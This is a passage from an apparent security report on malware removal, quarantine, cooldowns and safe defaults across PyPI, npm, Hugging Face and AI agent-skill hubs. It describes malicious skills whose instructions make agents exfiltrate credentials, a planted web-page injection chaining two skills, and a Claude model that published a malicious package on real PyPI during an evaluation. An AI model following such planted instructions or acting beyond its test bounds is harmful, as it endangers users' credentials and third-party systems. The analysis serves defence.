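| 18 hours | 1,836,000 | 734,000–918,000 |

The fake OpenAI model took about 18 hours to reach the top of Hugging Face's trending list. If the malicious code in LiteLLM had stayed available that long, there would have been about seven times as many malicious downloads. That estimate is probably too high, since installs fall at night and word of the attack would have spread.

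PyPI could not have acted within 30 minutes just by working faster, because nobody had reported anything by then. Acting at the moment of the first report would have prevented nearly half of the downloads. To prevent most of the rest, somebody has to notice the attack sooner, or users' installers have to wait before accepting a new version.

There are fewer victims than downloads, because the download count includes repeat downloads by build systems and copies taken by mirrors and security scanners. But a single download can be enough to start the next attack if the machine holds passwords the attacker can use.

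### Why automatic quarantine took longer for Telnyx

Trusted reporters triggered the quarantine of Telnyx without action by an administrator. Yet Telnyx's exposure time was 3 hours 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and quarantine took another 1 hour 57 minutes.

Automatic quarantine happens only once enough trusted people have looked at the same package. LiteLLM is so widely used that 13 people reported it, while a less popular package may not get a second report for a long time. This probably explains the delay, although two cases are too few to compare the methods. The main benefit of automation is that it works when no administrator is awake.

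A hub could shorten the wait by alerting the other trusted reporters as soon as one of them files a report. It could also use evidence it already has. A report deserves more weight if the release skipped the project's usual publishing workflow, as axios 1.14.1 did.

Requiring fewer reports before a quarantine would also make it faster, but would cause more false alarms. PyPI's original quarantine covers a whole project, including its safe versions. Quarantining LiteLLM by mistake for two hours would therefore cause about 204,000 failed installs.

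A malicious install does much more harm than a failed one. Suppose it does 100 times as much. Each minute of quarantine blocks about 1,700 installs, and if the reports are correct, about 780 of those would have delivered the malware. Blocking those 780 prevents as much harm as 78,000 failed installs would cause, which is about 46 times the harm done by the quarantine. On these assumptions, PyPI should quarantine LiteLLM even if such reports are right only one time in 46.

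The ratio of 100 is a guess, and a stolen cloud password can do far more harm than that. The conclusion also depends on reversing mistakes quickly, since the disruption grows the longer a wrongly quarantined project stays unavailable.

Quarantining only the new version would reduce disruption further, because most users could still get the previous version and few installs would fail. PyPI considered this in 2024 but put it off, because malware in a new release of an established project was rare among the cases it handled. The LiteLLM and Telnyx incidents were both of this kind. A model or agent hub that is building quarantine should make it work for single versions from the start.

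### What the response times leave out

PyPI handled 66% of its malware reports in 2025 within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took four days. This is a good record for more than 2,000 reports, but PyPI measures these times from when somebody reports the malware, so they don't include how long it was available before then.

*CHASE* (2026), a study of malicious PyPI packages, describes one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was uploaded in March 2021, and nobody discovered it until November 2024, after 37,100 downloads. Even if PyPI had removed it within a minute of the first report, people could have installed it for over three and a half years.

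PyPI's review of 2023–24 charts how long each malicious project stayed online, split into the time before it was reported and the time from report to removal. The total fell from months or days to hours or minutes over the first part of 2024. However, the chart leaves out malware reported at weekends, when removal was probably slowest.

Some unsafe uploads cause harm before anyone could realistically report them. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a Claude model published a malicious package on the real PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fifteen real systems ran it within an hour. One was a security company's malware scanner, which shows why download counts are a poor measure of how many victims there were.

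### Comparing npm, Hugging Face and ClawHub

Other hubs publish no record like PyPI's, so the best figures come from researchers, who use different clocks.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and 36 were gone within a day. These times are measured from upload to removal, so they include the wait for a report.

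Many of the removal times are upper limits, so the true median may be shorter. But Santos-Grueiro chose attacks that other people had documented, and most hit popular packages, where many users could notice something wrong. Malware in an obscure package may survive much longer.

Most of the times available for Hugging Face measure how long malware was online before an outsider found it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) tested a system that loads each new model in a controlled environment and monitors what the model does to the computer. The system found one malicious model within an hour of upload and another after three hours. Hugging Face disabled the second after the researchers reported it. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 had been online for three days when the system flagged it.

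The model that the system found within an hour already had 126 downloads. Automated programs probably made many of those downloads, since an unknown account seldom attracts 126 people that quickly. Even so, downloads this fast leave little time for a process that starts with a human report.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a snapshot of ClawHub from 20 April 2026. On 15 July, 23 were still in ClawHub's public records, 19 labelled "malicious" and four "suspicious". ClawHub or the publishers had removed the other 96% within those 86 days. It is unknown when in that period each skill was removed, or how long it had been online before the snapshot.

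| Hub | What happened | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Over 2,000 reports in 2025 | First report | Report handled | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 |
| PyPI | LiteLLM and Telnyx | Upload | Quarantine | 2h 32m and 3h 42m |
| npm, with two PyPI attacks | 41 releases under stolen credentials | Upload | Removal | Median 3.1 hours |
| Hugging Face | Two malicious models | Upload | Detection by outsiders | Within 1 hour; 3 hours |
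| Hugging Face | Fake Qwen2 model | Upload | Still online when outsiders flagged it | 3 days |
| ClawHub | 627 malicious skills | Snapshot | Follow-up | 96% gone after 86 days |
| skills.sh | Fake Paperclip skills | Malicious change | Removal | About three weeks |

The table does not show that npm is hundreds of times faster than ClawHub. The Paperclip case, in which one attacker used both PyPI and skills.sh, is the closest to a fair comparison.

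For each removal, a hub could publish when the upload became dangerous, when the first report arrived, when installs stopped, and how many downloads happened in between. It should give the slowest cases as well as the median, because one bad upload that stays online for years can do more harm than many that are removed quickly.

### The 487 repositories of TrojanPony

Removing the original upload may leave many copies. In July 2026, an attacker began publishing fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents, in a campaign that the security company AIR Security calls TrojanPony. The fakes did everything the originals did and also installed a Windows trojan. The first account behind them no longer exists, but AIR Security counted 487 public GitHub repositories that still carried the malware on 26 November.

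凤凰网's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, breaks the total of more than 480 repositories down into 413 forks of the malicious skills, 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of GTA VI, 20 hijacked repositories belonging to a legitimate developer, and three fake AI desktop applications. A fork is a copy of a repository under another person's account, and it can remain after the original disappears.

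GitHub can disable the forks, but it should tell their owners why, since some may have copied a skill they liked without knowing about the trojan. Deleting the hijacked repositories, one of which (learning-cmake) had 3,300 stars, would punish a victim. GitHub would do better to restore the last clean version, cancel the stolen token and remove the workflow that, according to ThreatRoundup, the attacker added to send the project's secrets to a Telegram chat.

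The copies should not have been hard to find. Every wave of the campaign used a renamed but genuine updater from the text editor Notepad++, which started the attack by loading a malicious file beside it called `libcurl.dll`. A search for this unusual pair of files would catch both unchanged forks and later versions, in which the attacker padded the malicious file to between 8 and 16 megabytes. An exact fingerprint would find only the unchanged forks, because padding changes the fingerprint.

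Outside databases were little help because nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. An operator that confirms malware should submit the files itself so that other hubs don't have to discover the same attack separately. It should then search its whole catalogue for copies.

Attackers also make new copies after a removal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw the same malicious skills reappear on ClawHub under new names and authors. An operator should therefore keep the fingerprints and distinctive text of everything it removes and compare each new upload with them.

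### Catalogues, mirrors and caches

When Liu and colleagues reported the 157 malicious skills they had found, the two catalogues that listed them removed every one. But these catalogues mainly index public GitHub repositories, so taking a skill off the list doesn't delete it, and another catalogue can still find the same repository. A catalogue that removes a malicious skill should also report the repository to GitHub.

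An upload can remain available after its source disappears if a distributor keeps its own copy. Go, a programming language from Google, has a public proxy that stores modules (Go's packages) so that programs can still be built if the original goes missing. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) studied a campaign that copied legitimate Go modules and added malware, and found 2,289 malicious versions through the proxy's records.

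The paper's clearest evidence comes from 74 malicious repositories that were already gone from GitHub in June 2025. A month later, the proxy still supplied the malicious version from every one. By August, 1,586 of the 2,289 versions had no visible GitHub repository, and the proxy had supplied at least 99.4% of those 1,586 in July. This is weaker evidence, because some of the repositories may still have been on GitHub in July.

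After Bae and Yagemann reported the campaign, GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions. The researchers' search of GitHub alone had missed 83% of the malicious versions in the proxy, so an investigator who relied on GitHub would not have known to ask the Go team to remove those versions.

Package mirrors create the same problem. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) warned that a mirror might copy malware and remove it more slowly than PyPI did. ClawHub has to delete its own copies of skills, even if the author's GitHub repository is gone. Companies that keep internal mirrors of Hugging Face or ClawHub need a feed of removals that their software can follow automatically.

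Copies on users' machines are the hardest to reach. During the Shai-Hulud outbreak, cached packages were still infecting people hours after npm had removed the originals. Models are large, so people have good reason to keep them on disk and load them many times. If a malicious pickle runs whenever someone loads it, deleting it from the hub doesn't protect people who already have a copy.

### The models that Civitai banned

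In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model site Civitai announced a ban on models that recreate real people. People had used these models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models. By July, more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media.

Civitai gave uploaders short notice before deleting their models. Users organised on Discord to save the models, and somebody wrote a program that could copy them to Hugging Face in batches. Notice is fair to people whose work breaks a new rule, but here it also gave others time to make copies. Civitai could have let uploaders download their own files for a few weeks while blocking downloads by everyone else.

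The copies had bland names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. Users could instead enter a model's old name, old address or SHA-256 hash on a separate website, which linked to the copy on Hugging Face.

That website also made the copies easy to find. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of the deleted models and their hashes, and a journalist used it to locate the copies. Hugging Face could have done the same with a list from Civitai, and could have blocked exact copies as people uploaded them.

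A model could have matched without breaking Hugging Face's rules, which, 404 Media points out, do not explicitly forbid every model of a real person. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might have wanted them for satire. Hugging Face would have needed to review the matches or adopt Civitai's broader rule. Either would have been easier than searching through three million models, some with names like "Test model".

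Uploaders can defeat an exact hash match by changing a single byte. These uploaders had some reason not to, since people could then no longer use the hash to check that they had the original model. But a determined group could do it anyway, so matching hashes is an easy first step but an incomplete defence.

### Compressed versions of models

Hashes are much less useful when people routinely convert a model to other formats. A compressed version has different contents and therefore a different hash, even though it behaves almost like the original.

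*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions, or 2.4 for each original. A language model classified the repositories, so the counts are approximate. The most copied producer, huihui-ai, had published 192 originals, and other people had made about 1,800 compressed versions of them.

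If Hugging Face removes only the original model, most users may not notice, because they usually want the compressed version, which runs on an ordinary computer. So when the hub removes a model for its behaviour, it should normally remove conversions too, since compression doesn't eliminate the behaviour that broke the rule.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions that 10a Labs found, which makes dealing with copies easier than it sounds. Hugging Face could send such accounts a list of removed models and require them to take down their conversions of those models and refuse new requests for them. The largest account, mradermacher, runs a public request system, so without this rule a user could ask for a removed model again.

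Banning at least some of these accounts would be a mistake. One of the three, RichardErkhov, had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were uncensored. Another, Triangle104, and its 936 compressed versions disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them.

Hugging Face could also look for conversions itself. Many uploaders name the original on the converted model's page. For the few models that matter most, Hugging Face could run the common conversion tools and record the hashes of the resulting weights. This would probably catch conversions made with the same tools and settings, but not those made after altering the model.

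None of this affects copies on other services. 10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub applications that used uncensored models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, while only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Removing models from Hugging Face can still reduce the supply of new models, but it won't disable most existing applications.

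### Shared records of removed uploads

Package registries have public databases of known malware, including the GitHub Advisory Database and OSV, which covers many programming languages. A company can automatically check the packages it uses against these databases, including packages that the registry deleted long ago.

Such records also show which names attackers might reuse. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined the package names that AI models suggest when they write code. Thirteen of the npm names had belonged to malware, and npm had replaced each package with a harmless placeholder. Ten of the PyPI names also had malware records, but their packages were gone.

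An AI model may keep recommending a malicious package because its training data predates the removal. A placeholder makes this harmless because nobody else can register the name. Another 15 of the suggested npm names belonged to packages that were no longer available, and two of those had malware records. An attacker who managed to register one of these names could exploit it the same way as an invented name.

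Skills need shared records at least as much as packages do, because the same skill can appear in many catalogues. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven catalogues. The researchers reported all 400 and were still waiting for confirmation from the platforms when the paper was published. A shared database could have alerted the other six catalogues when one confirmed a malicious skill.

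A useful record for a model or skill would contain its owner and name, the affected versions, the hashes of the harmful files and the dates when it was available. For an instruction attack, the record should also include the malicious instruction, since changing one word elsewhere in the skill changes the hash. Hubs should label malware separately from policy violations, because a company will want to block a credential stealer everywhere, but a model that Civitai bans may be acceptable on another site.

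Operators also have to preserve the evidence behind these records. PyPI used to delete malware reports along with the project, but it has kept them since March 2024 and offers them privately to interested researchers. Quarantine also helps, because analysts can still study the files after users lose access to them.

### Warning people who already installed it

An advisory reaches companies that check for advisories, but many other people will never see it. PyPI does not require an account to download a package, so it can't email everyone who installed LiteLLM that morning.

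A registry can alert users who already have a package by publishing a status that their software can check. PyPI now publishes a machine-readable status for each project, which can be active, archived or quarantined. An installer could check the status of packages already on the machine and warn the user about any that are quarantined. This works only if the installer makes that check and somebody runs the installer again.

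Agents could do this better by checking the status of every installed skill each time they start. If ClawHub had marked a skill as malicious, the agent could refuse to load it and tell the user. The list of malicious skills would have to come straight from the hub, because attackers could disable good skills if agents accepted a list from any website.

Hugging Face users must log in to accept the conditions of a restricted-access model, so the hub could also contact those users directly. For public models, the loading library could check for a warning whenever it has an internet connection.

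The message has to include what to do next, because removing the upload may not repair the damage. AIR Security advises TrojanPony victims to reinstall the computer's operating system and use a different device to change every password and key the computer held. A user of the project-init skill would have to delete the entry the skill added to the coding agent's settings. If the message read only "This skill is no longer available", neither user would learn that they were still in danger.

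False warnings also do harm. If a hub warns everyone who downloaded an item on the basis of an unconfirmed report, thousands of people may spend a day replacing passwords for no reason. It makes sense to stop new installs on suspicion but wait for confirmation before warning past users, unless the evidence is already overwhelming.

### Appeals against wrongful removal

Only one of PyPI's first 140 quarantined projects was restored, so wrongful quarantine seems to have been rare. But administrators had chosen those projects by hand. Wrongful quarantines could be more common once a few outside reports can trigger quarantine automatically, and more common still on agent hubs, where reviewers often disagree about whether a skill is malicious.

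Owners have their best chance to object during quarantine, because PyPI can easily lift a quarantine but can rarely restore a deleted project. PyPI wrote standard messages explaining the violation and how to correct it, and had used them with more than 20 owners by the end of 2024. A new hub should send such a message automatically when it quarantines an upload, naming the rule, the suspicious file and a date by which a person will decide. The message can leave out details that would help an attacker evade the scanner.

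Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. Appeals for popular projects should come first, because a wrongful quarantine of LiteLLM blocks 1,700 installs a minute. An appeal for an unused package can wait until the next working day. If the owner wins, the hub also has to correct any shared record it created, or other hubs and companies may continue to block the harmless upload after the hub has restored it.

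Owners of hijacked projects need a different process, since they usually agree that the malicious version should be removed. After the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, PyPI worked with both teams to replace their tokens and remove the bad releases, and both teams then adopted trusted publishing. A hub should check that the real owner controls the account again before giving a project back, because an attacker who still has the login could appeal in the owner's name.

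## Choosing what a download may do by default

Scanning and reporting work only if somebody recognises a bad upload. A restrictive default on the user's computer limits what any download can do, including one that nobody suspects yet. It also protects people who never read a warning or open a settings file.

npm spent ten years testing the alternative, which is to let careful users protect themselves. In January 2016, a researcher showed npm that an install script could add itself to the victim's own packages and publish them, creating a worm. According to CERT/CC (2016), a centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, npm confirmed that install scripts worked as intended and had no plan to change them. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* advised worried users to add `--ignore-scripts` to the install command. *Defeating the npm worm* (2016) objected that this left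 every default unchanged, so the threat remained.

In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm spread through install scripts in npm packages. Anyone who followed npm's advice would have been safe from those scripts, but the worm still reached hundreds of packages, so many npm publishers evidently had not followed it.

### What npm 12 changed

npm 12 came out on 8 July 2026. It downloads a project's dependencies as before but skips their install scripts unless the project allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block also covers a compile step that npm used to run for any package containing a file called `binding.gyp`, even if the package declared no script. npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry, unless the user allows them. The project's own scripts still run.

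Attackers had already used `binding.gyp` files to run code. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) describes waves of malware, called Miasma, that got past scanners this way because the scanners checked only the declared scripts.

A developer makes exceptions with the command `npm approve-scripts`, which adds a package to a list in the project's manifest. Colleagues and build systems then follow the same list. An approval normally covers only the installed version, while a refusal covers every version. npm's *Make install scripts opt-in*, the proposal behind the change, rules out approving a range of versions because a range would include releases nobody has seen.

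Two other parts of the design would suit AI hubs. npm checks approvals against the identity the installer recorded when it fetched the package, because a package's own files can give any name. npm also ignores approval lists inside dependencies, so a package cannot approve itself.

### What broke, and why the change took ten years

When npm skips a script, it prints a warning and finishes the installation. Some packages fail later, when a program tries to load a component that npm never compiled. Gooding lists the database library better-sqlite3 and the password library bcrypt among the packages that need approval, along with tools such as Playwright and Electron, whose scripts download a separate program. An error that appears days after installation is hard to trace to a skipped script. A stricter setting makes the installation fail immediately, which is better for build systems.

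Some careful users already block install scripts with npm's old `ignore-scripts` setting. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, warns that this setting can override the new list of approved scripts, so those scripts still don't run and npm may report that nothing needs approval.

WordPress paused its upgrade to npm 12 but copied the new defaults into its npm 11 settings, where it blocks install scripts for every dependency. A newsroom that tried similar controls in pnpm expected from the start to need exceptions, according to pnpm (2025).

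npm had reasons for waiting. In 2016 it told CERT/CC that it had weighed security against usefulness, and that any measure short of disabling scripts would mean guessing what each script would do. It planned to stop a worm by halting publication and withdrawing the infected packages. In 2021 it rejected a proposal to block scripts because the change would have been too disruptive, according to JamieMagee (2026), in *[RFC] Make install scripts opt-in*. Many packages still compiled components on the user's machine at that time.

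Popular tools such as esbuild now publish a ready-made version for each type of computer, so fewer packages need an install script. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* cites 2022 research that found install scripts in only about 2.2% of npm packages. pnpm had also blocked these scripts by default since January 2025, so npm had 18 months of another installer's experience to learn from. Before blocking any scripts, npm added warnings to version 11 that showed developers which of their packages would be affected. An AI hub could also warn developers before it enforces a restriction.

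### Testing the new default against real attacks

The new default would have stopped the axios attack on anyone who only installed the package, because axios never imported the malicious dependency and the dependency's trojan could start only through the install script. Gooding writes that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation.

Attackers can respond by putting malicious code in the package itself, where it runs when a program imports it, but this reaches fewer machines. According to npm's proposal, some build systems install packages they never run, and a package installed because of a typo does nothing until a program imports it. But an attacker who controlled axios would lose little, because programs import it all the time.

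The default also protects only people who have upgraded. Most developers get npm with Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In June, npm (2026) asked the Node.js release team to put npm 12 into Node.js 24 and 26, which most people use, instead of only the next major version. It is unclear whether the team agreed.

Python has not made the same change. *Install script allowlists* (2026), a comparison of package managers, finds that pip still has no list of packages that may run code during installation. Somebody asked for a safer approach in 2012, in a request titled "pip should not execute arbitrary code from the Internet". Users can refuse all source packages with one option and then name exceptions. The newer installer uv lets users choose which packages may build from source, but they must set this up themselves.

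### Safer defaults for loading models

PyTorch restricted pickles before npm restricted scripts. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function by default calls only functions on a list of those that ordinary weights need. Users can add functions to the list or set `weights_only=False` to remove the restriction. In earlier versions, where users had to turn the restriction on themselves, a serious bug let malicious files run code despite it.

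Hugging Face's `transformers` library leaves `trust_remote_code` off by default, so a model's custom Python files don't run unless the user agrees. As a further protection, it saves new models as safetensors and prefers that format over pickle when a repository offers both. Users can still load a pickle if a repository has nothing else.

The exception for custom code is much broader than npm's. Setting `trust_remote_code` approves all the code that the model needs from the repository. It also approves whatever the owner adds later, unless the user names a revision. Pages for such models often include the setting in their sample code, so a user who copies the sample gives permission without deciding to.

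There don't seem to be reliable figures for how often users switch these protections off. Hugging Face could estimate this for custom code from its logs, because `transformers` normally fetches the Python files only after the user has agreed to run them. People who download whole repositories would inflate the count.

Users have a motive to switch these restrictions off. *PickleBall*'s strict lists blocked about a fifth of the harmless files in its test. PyTorch uses a different list, but it also rejects some harmless models, and its error message includes instructions for removing the restriction. Someone who wants to use a model right away will probably follow them. A hub could reduce the temptation by offering a safetensors copy of any popular model that fails to load.

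Restricted loading should have stopped the fake Qwen2 model, whose pickle contained a reverse shell, if the user had a recent version of PyTorch and had not turned it off. It could not have stopped the fake OpenAI model, whose page told people to run `start.bat`, because loading defaults don't affect a script that the user runs directly.

### Waiting a few days before installing

A cooldown is a setting that makes an installer ignore versions published in the last few days. If the newest release of a library is an hour old, the installer uses an earlier one. After the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks, PyPI recommended cooldowns and used three days as its example.

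Both attacks were over within four hours of the upload, so a three-day wait would have outlasted them. A one-day wait would also have been enough, and it would have covered 36 of the 41 hijacked releases that Santos-Grueiro studied.

| Tool | How to set a cooldown | Default |
|---|---|---|
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to`; accepts a period such as three days from version 26.1 | None |
| uv | `exclude-newer` | None |
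| npm | `min-release-age` | None |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | 24 hours, from version 11 |
| Yarn | A minimum release age | Three days, in recent versions |
| Dependabot | `cooldown` | Three days, since 14 July 2026 |

The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* recommends Yarn to the university's developers partly because Yarn has a cooldown on by default, which delays the installation of newly published versions. Users of pip, uv and npm have to learn about cooldowns and set one up themselves. The `--ignore-scripts` option, which stops packages from running scripts during installation, had the same weakness for ten years.

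Critics of cooldowns argue that somebody has to install a bad version before anyone can notice it, so if everyone waited three days, the attack would only come three days later. The LiteLLM case partly supports this, since some of the users who reported the bad version had probably installed it.

Supporters reply that security companies and researchers scan new uploads without waiting for a victim. For example, trusted reporters triggered the Telnyx quarantine. The Paperclip attacker's two PyPI packages are better evidence. They were new and had no established users, yet outsiders spotted both within two hours, so scanning is a more likely explanation than complaints from victims.

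Scanners miss some malicious packages, though. The credential stealer that *CHASE* describes stayed on PyPI for over three years. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* reported that eight malicious packages had passed 40,000 downloads and that advisories did not cover all the threats. A cooldown therefore helps more with popular packages, which researchers watch closely, than with obscure ones.

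Attackers could also write malware that does nothing for a week, which would make it harder to spot by its behaviour. According to Cambridge's guidance, people discovered recent attackers so fast because they tried to take as much as possible as quickly as possible. Even if the malware were delayed, a cooldown would still give the real maintainer three days to notice a release that nobody on the project had made.

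The main drawback of waiting to install new versions is that it delays urgent security fixes. A project that ignores every new version for three days also ignores any that repairs a flaw attackers are already using. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, therefore skip the wait for security updates. Users of pip and uv can set the wait to zero for a single installation, and npm now warns users when the wait blocks a fix.

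The exemption should depend on a published security advisory that names the fixed version. If it depended on the release notes, an attacker could get a malicious release exempted by describing it as an urgent fix.

### Cooldowns for models and skills

Waiting is useful only if an old version stays the same. Until July 2026, somebody with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a PyPI release that was years old. PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. Trent reports that this inconveniences few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the original release.

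A program that requests a Hugging Face model by name normally gets the latest files. The hub keeps the history of each repository, so the loading library could instead fetch the newest revision that is at least three days old. A model created yesterday would have no such revision, so the library would have to refuse the download or ask the user, unless the hub had exempted the verified organisation that published the model.

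A three-day cooldown may be too short for skills. The fake Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks after the attacker changed them, so a user with that cooldown would have received the malicious version on the fourth day. A short cooldown would do little good unless the agent hub found bad skills much faster.

### What an installed skill can reach

Skills normally have no separate permissions, so an agent follows a skill's instructions with whatever access the agent already has. This may include the user's files, command line, network connection and saved passwords. Installing a skill usually just copies a folder, and the user isn't asked to approve anything else.

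*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much of this access skills could use. The study covered 6,309 listings, 3,947 from SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub, and left out the most popular skills and those that nobody used. A language model read every file in each skill. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sealed environment, and a second model reviewed the records of most of these runs.

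| What the skill's files would let it do | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Use passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| At least one power that the researchers class as elevated | 70% |

Only 338 skills (5.4%) were judged malicious or suspicious, and about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools. Pandey and colleagues also read 140 of the apparently harmless skills in full and found no missed attacks. Most of the powerful skills therefore seem benign, but default access still matters because a benign skill with broad access can do harm if somebody feeds it hostile text.

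The percentages are estimates by a scanner that the researchers' own company, Metano Labs, builds and operates. In a test of 89 scans, a repeat scan gave the same verdict only 84% of the time, and the mismatches were mostly for skills near the threshold. Half of the skills had files that would allow them to use the command line, but only about one in 12 used it in the test runs. A single run tries only part of what a skill can do, so the true figure for ordinary use is probably between the two.

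The most useful result for setting defaults is that only 397 skills (6%) could both use credentials and send data over the network, the combination a password stealer needs. If an agent asked for approval whenever a skill had any elevated power, it would interrupt seven installations in ten. If it asked only about this combination, it would interrupt about one in 16, and users might then read the question.

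Pandey and colleagues suggest that hubs review such combinations by hand. If the 6% held for all of ClawHub, the hub would have about 4,300 of these skills. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person around 18 working weeks, so the hub could start with the most installed.

### Limiting what the agent can do

**Declared permissions** take little effort, because the author only has to fill in a field. But only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers used the standard's field for listing tools that the agent may use without asking. Pandey and colleagues found that 59% of those lists omitted something the skill's files could do, while 39% included something the files didn't appear to need. Authors also can't use the field to declare access to passwords.

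The field also doesn't limit which tools an agent can use. In Claude Code, the listed tools run without a prompt and all other tools remain available. npm ignores approval lists inside packages, and agents should likewise ignore this field until the user has confirmed it.

**Approval prompts** let the user decide but interrupt them repeatedly. JamieMagee opposed a plan to make npm users review every script again after each update, arguing that people would click through without reading. Agents often offer an "always allow" button to reduce the interruptions. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scan Before You Install* that the agent can then run a matching command from any skill without asking again. If a user chooses "always allow" for a trusted skill's file-transfer command, a malicious skill may be able to run that command too.

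**Isolated environments** limit what a download can do even if nobody reads a prompt. According to *Install script allowlists*, opam, the package manager for the OCaml language, has built packages in a sandbox since 2018, with no network access and permission to write to only a few folders. Swift's package manager lets certain plugins request more access and asks the user before granting it.

A build needs very little from the user's computer, so these limits rarely get in its way. But an agent may need to read the user's email and look things up online, and any folder or website the user adds to the sandbox is also available to a malicious skill. Sandboxes can also have bugs. One flaw let code escape the build sandboxes of both Nix and Guix, two other package managers.

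**Separate credentials** limit what a thief can do with a stolen password. A user can give the agent its own account, which might be allowed to read only one code repository, or to draft emails but not send them. Setting this up takes time for every service, and some services offer only keys with full access. Separate credentials also don't help when the task itself requires a dangerous permission, such as paying bills.

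These controls work best together. Downloads should run in an isolated environment by default, because this protects even users who would approve any prompt. Prompts can then be rare enough to deserve attention, and separate credentials reduce the damage when a user wrongly approves one.

Default settings differ widely between agents, and developers change them often. As of early 2026, OpenClaw ran commands from its owner's main session directly on the host computer, while Claude Code asked before it edited files or ran most commands. Both had optional sandboxes. OpenAI's Codex ran commands in a sandbox that blocked network access and usually limited writing to the project folder, although commands could still read other files. Of the three, Codex was the closest to npm 12, because its restrictions applied unless users chose otherwise.

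### Skills that are dangerous only together

Two benign skills can create a danger that neither poses alone. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that copies the user's cloud passwords into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author treats recent files in that folder as error reports and uploads them to a public site. An attacker could plant text on a web page that gets the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, which would publish the passwords.

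Gandhi and colleagues looked for such combinations in 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories and found two. One paired a skill that retrieved past conversations with a skill that posted to Slack, the workplace chat service. The other paired a feed monitor with a tool for diagnosing login problems, and could expose a login token. The researchers built working attacks for both. There may be more such combinations, because their tool could find only the kinds of connections it was built to recognise, and users install skills from more than 75 repositories.

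A hub that scans each skill separately will miss these cases, and it usually has no record of what else a user has installed. Someone with 30 skills has 435 possible pairs. The agent's software is better placed to check because it has access to all the installed skills and can detect when one writes passwords to a folder from which another uploads files.

A good default would also make the combinations harder to create. The agent could load only the skills needed for the current task and give each task its own temporary folder. In the backup example, the debugging skill would then find no archive to upload, unless the attacker started both skills within the same task. But users would have to move files between tasks themselves.

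### One password stealer under two sets of defaults

Suppose a skill called invoice-sorter sorts invoices, but its instructions also tell the agent to collect the user's cloud password file "to confirm the account" and send it to an outside address. A user installs the skill and asks the agent to sort the invoices for May.

| Step | Open defaults | Restricted defaults |
|---|---|---|
| The user installs the skill | The agent accepts the author's list of tools to run without asking | The agent ignores the list |
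| The agent starts the task | It can open every file that the user can | It can open only the invoice folder |
| The instructions ask for the password file | The agent reads it | The file is not in the environment |
| The instructions ask for an upload | The upload succeeds | The sandbox blocks it and the agent shows the user the address |
| The task ends | The invoices are in order and the attacker has the password | The invoices are in order and the user has a reason to report the skill |

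With the restricted defaults, this user only has to decide which folder to share. A legitimate invoice skill that looks up exchange rates would need a second approval, to access the website that supplies them.

The attacker could exploit that by describing the outside address as an exchange-rate service. Some users would approve the address, and the agent would then send it any data the agent could access. The attacker would get the May invoices, which could be confidential, but not the password to the cloud account.

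## Dividing enforcement among the community, the operator and the law

When a sandbox blocks a suspicious upload, the user has good reason to report the skill. Someone then has to read the report, decide whether the skill breaks a rule, remove it if it does, and answer the author's complaint. On package registries, a few paid staff share this work with volunteers, security companies and ordinary users. AI hubs have plenty to review, but their users have so far given little visible help.

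### Who does the work at PyPI, and who pays for it

PyPI has one full-time safety employee, Mike Fiedler. A handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters help him, according to Hopper (2026) in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*. People create 8,000 to 24,000 projects on PyPI each month.

Besides dealing with malware, PyPI resolved 2,221 requests in 2025 from people locked out of their accounts. This is also security work, because a thief can pose as a maintainer who has lost a password. PyPI also handled more than 500 requests about the ownership of project names. It once had a nine-month backlog of these requests, but now takes less than a week on average to give them a first look.

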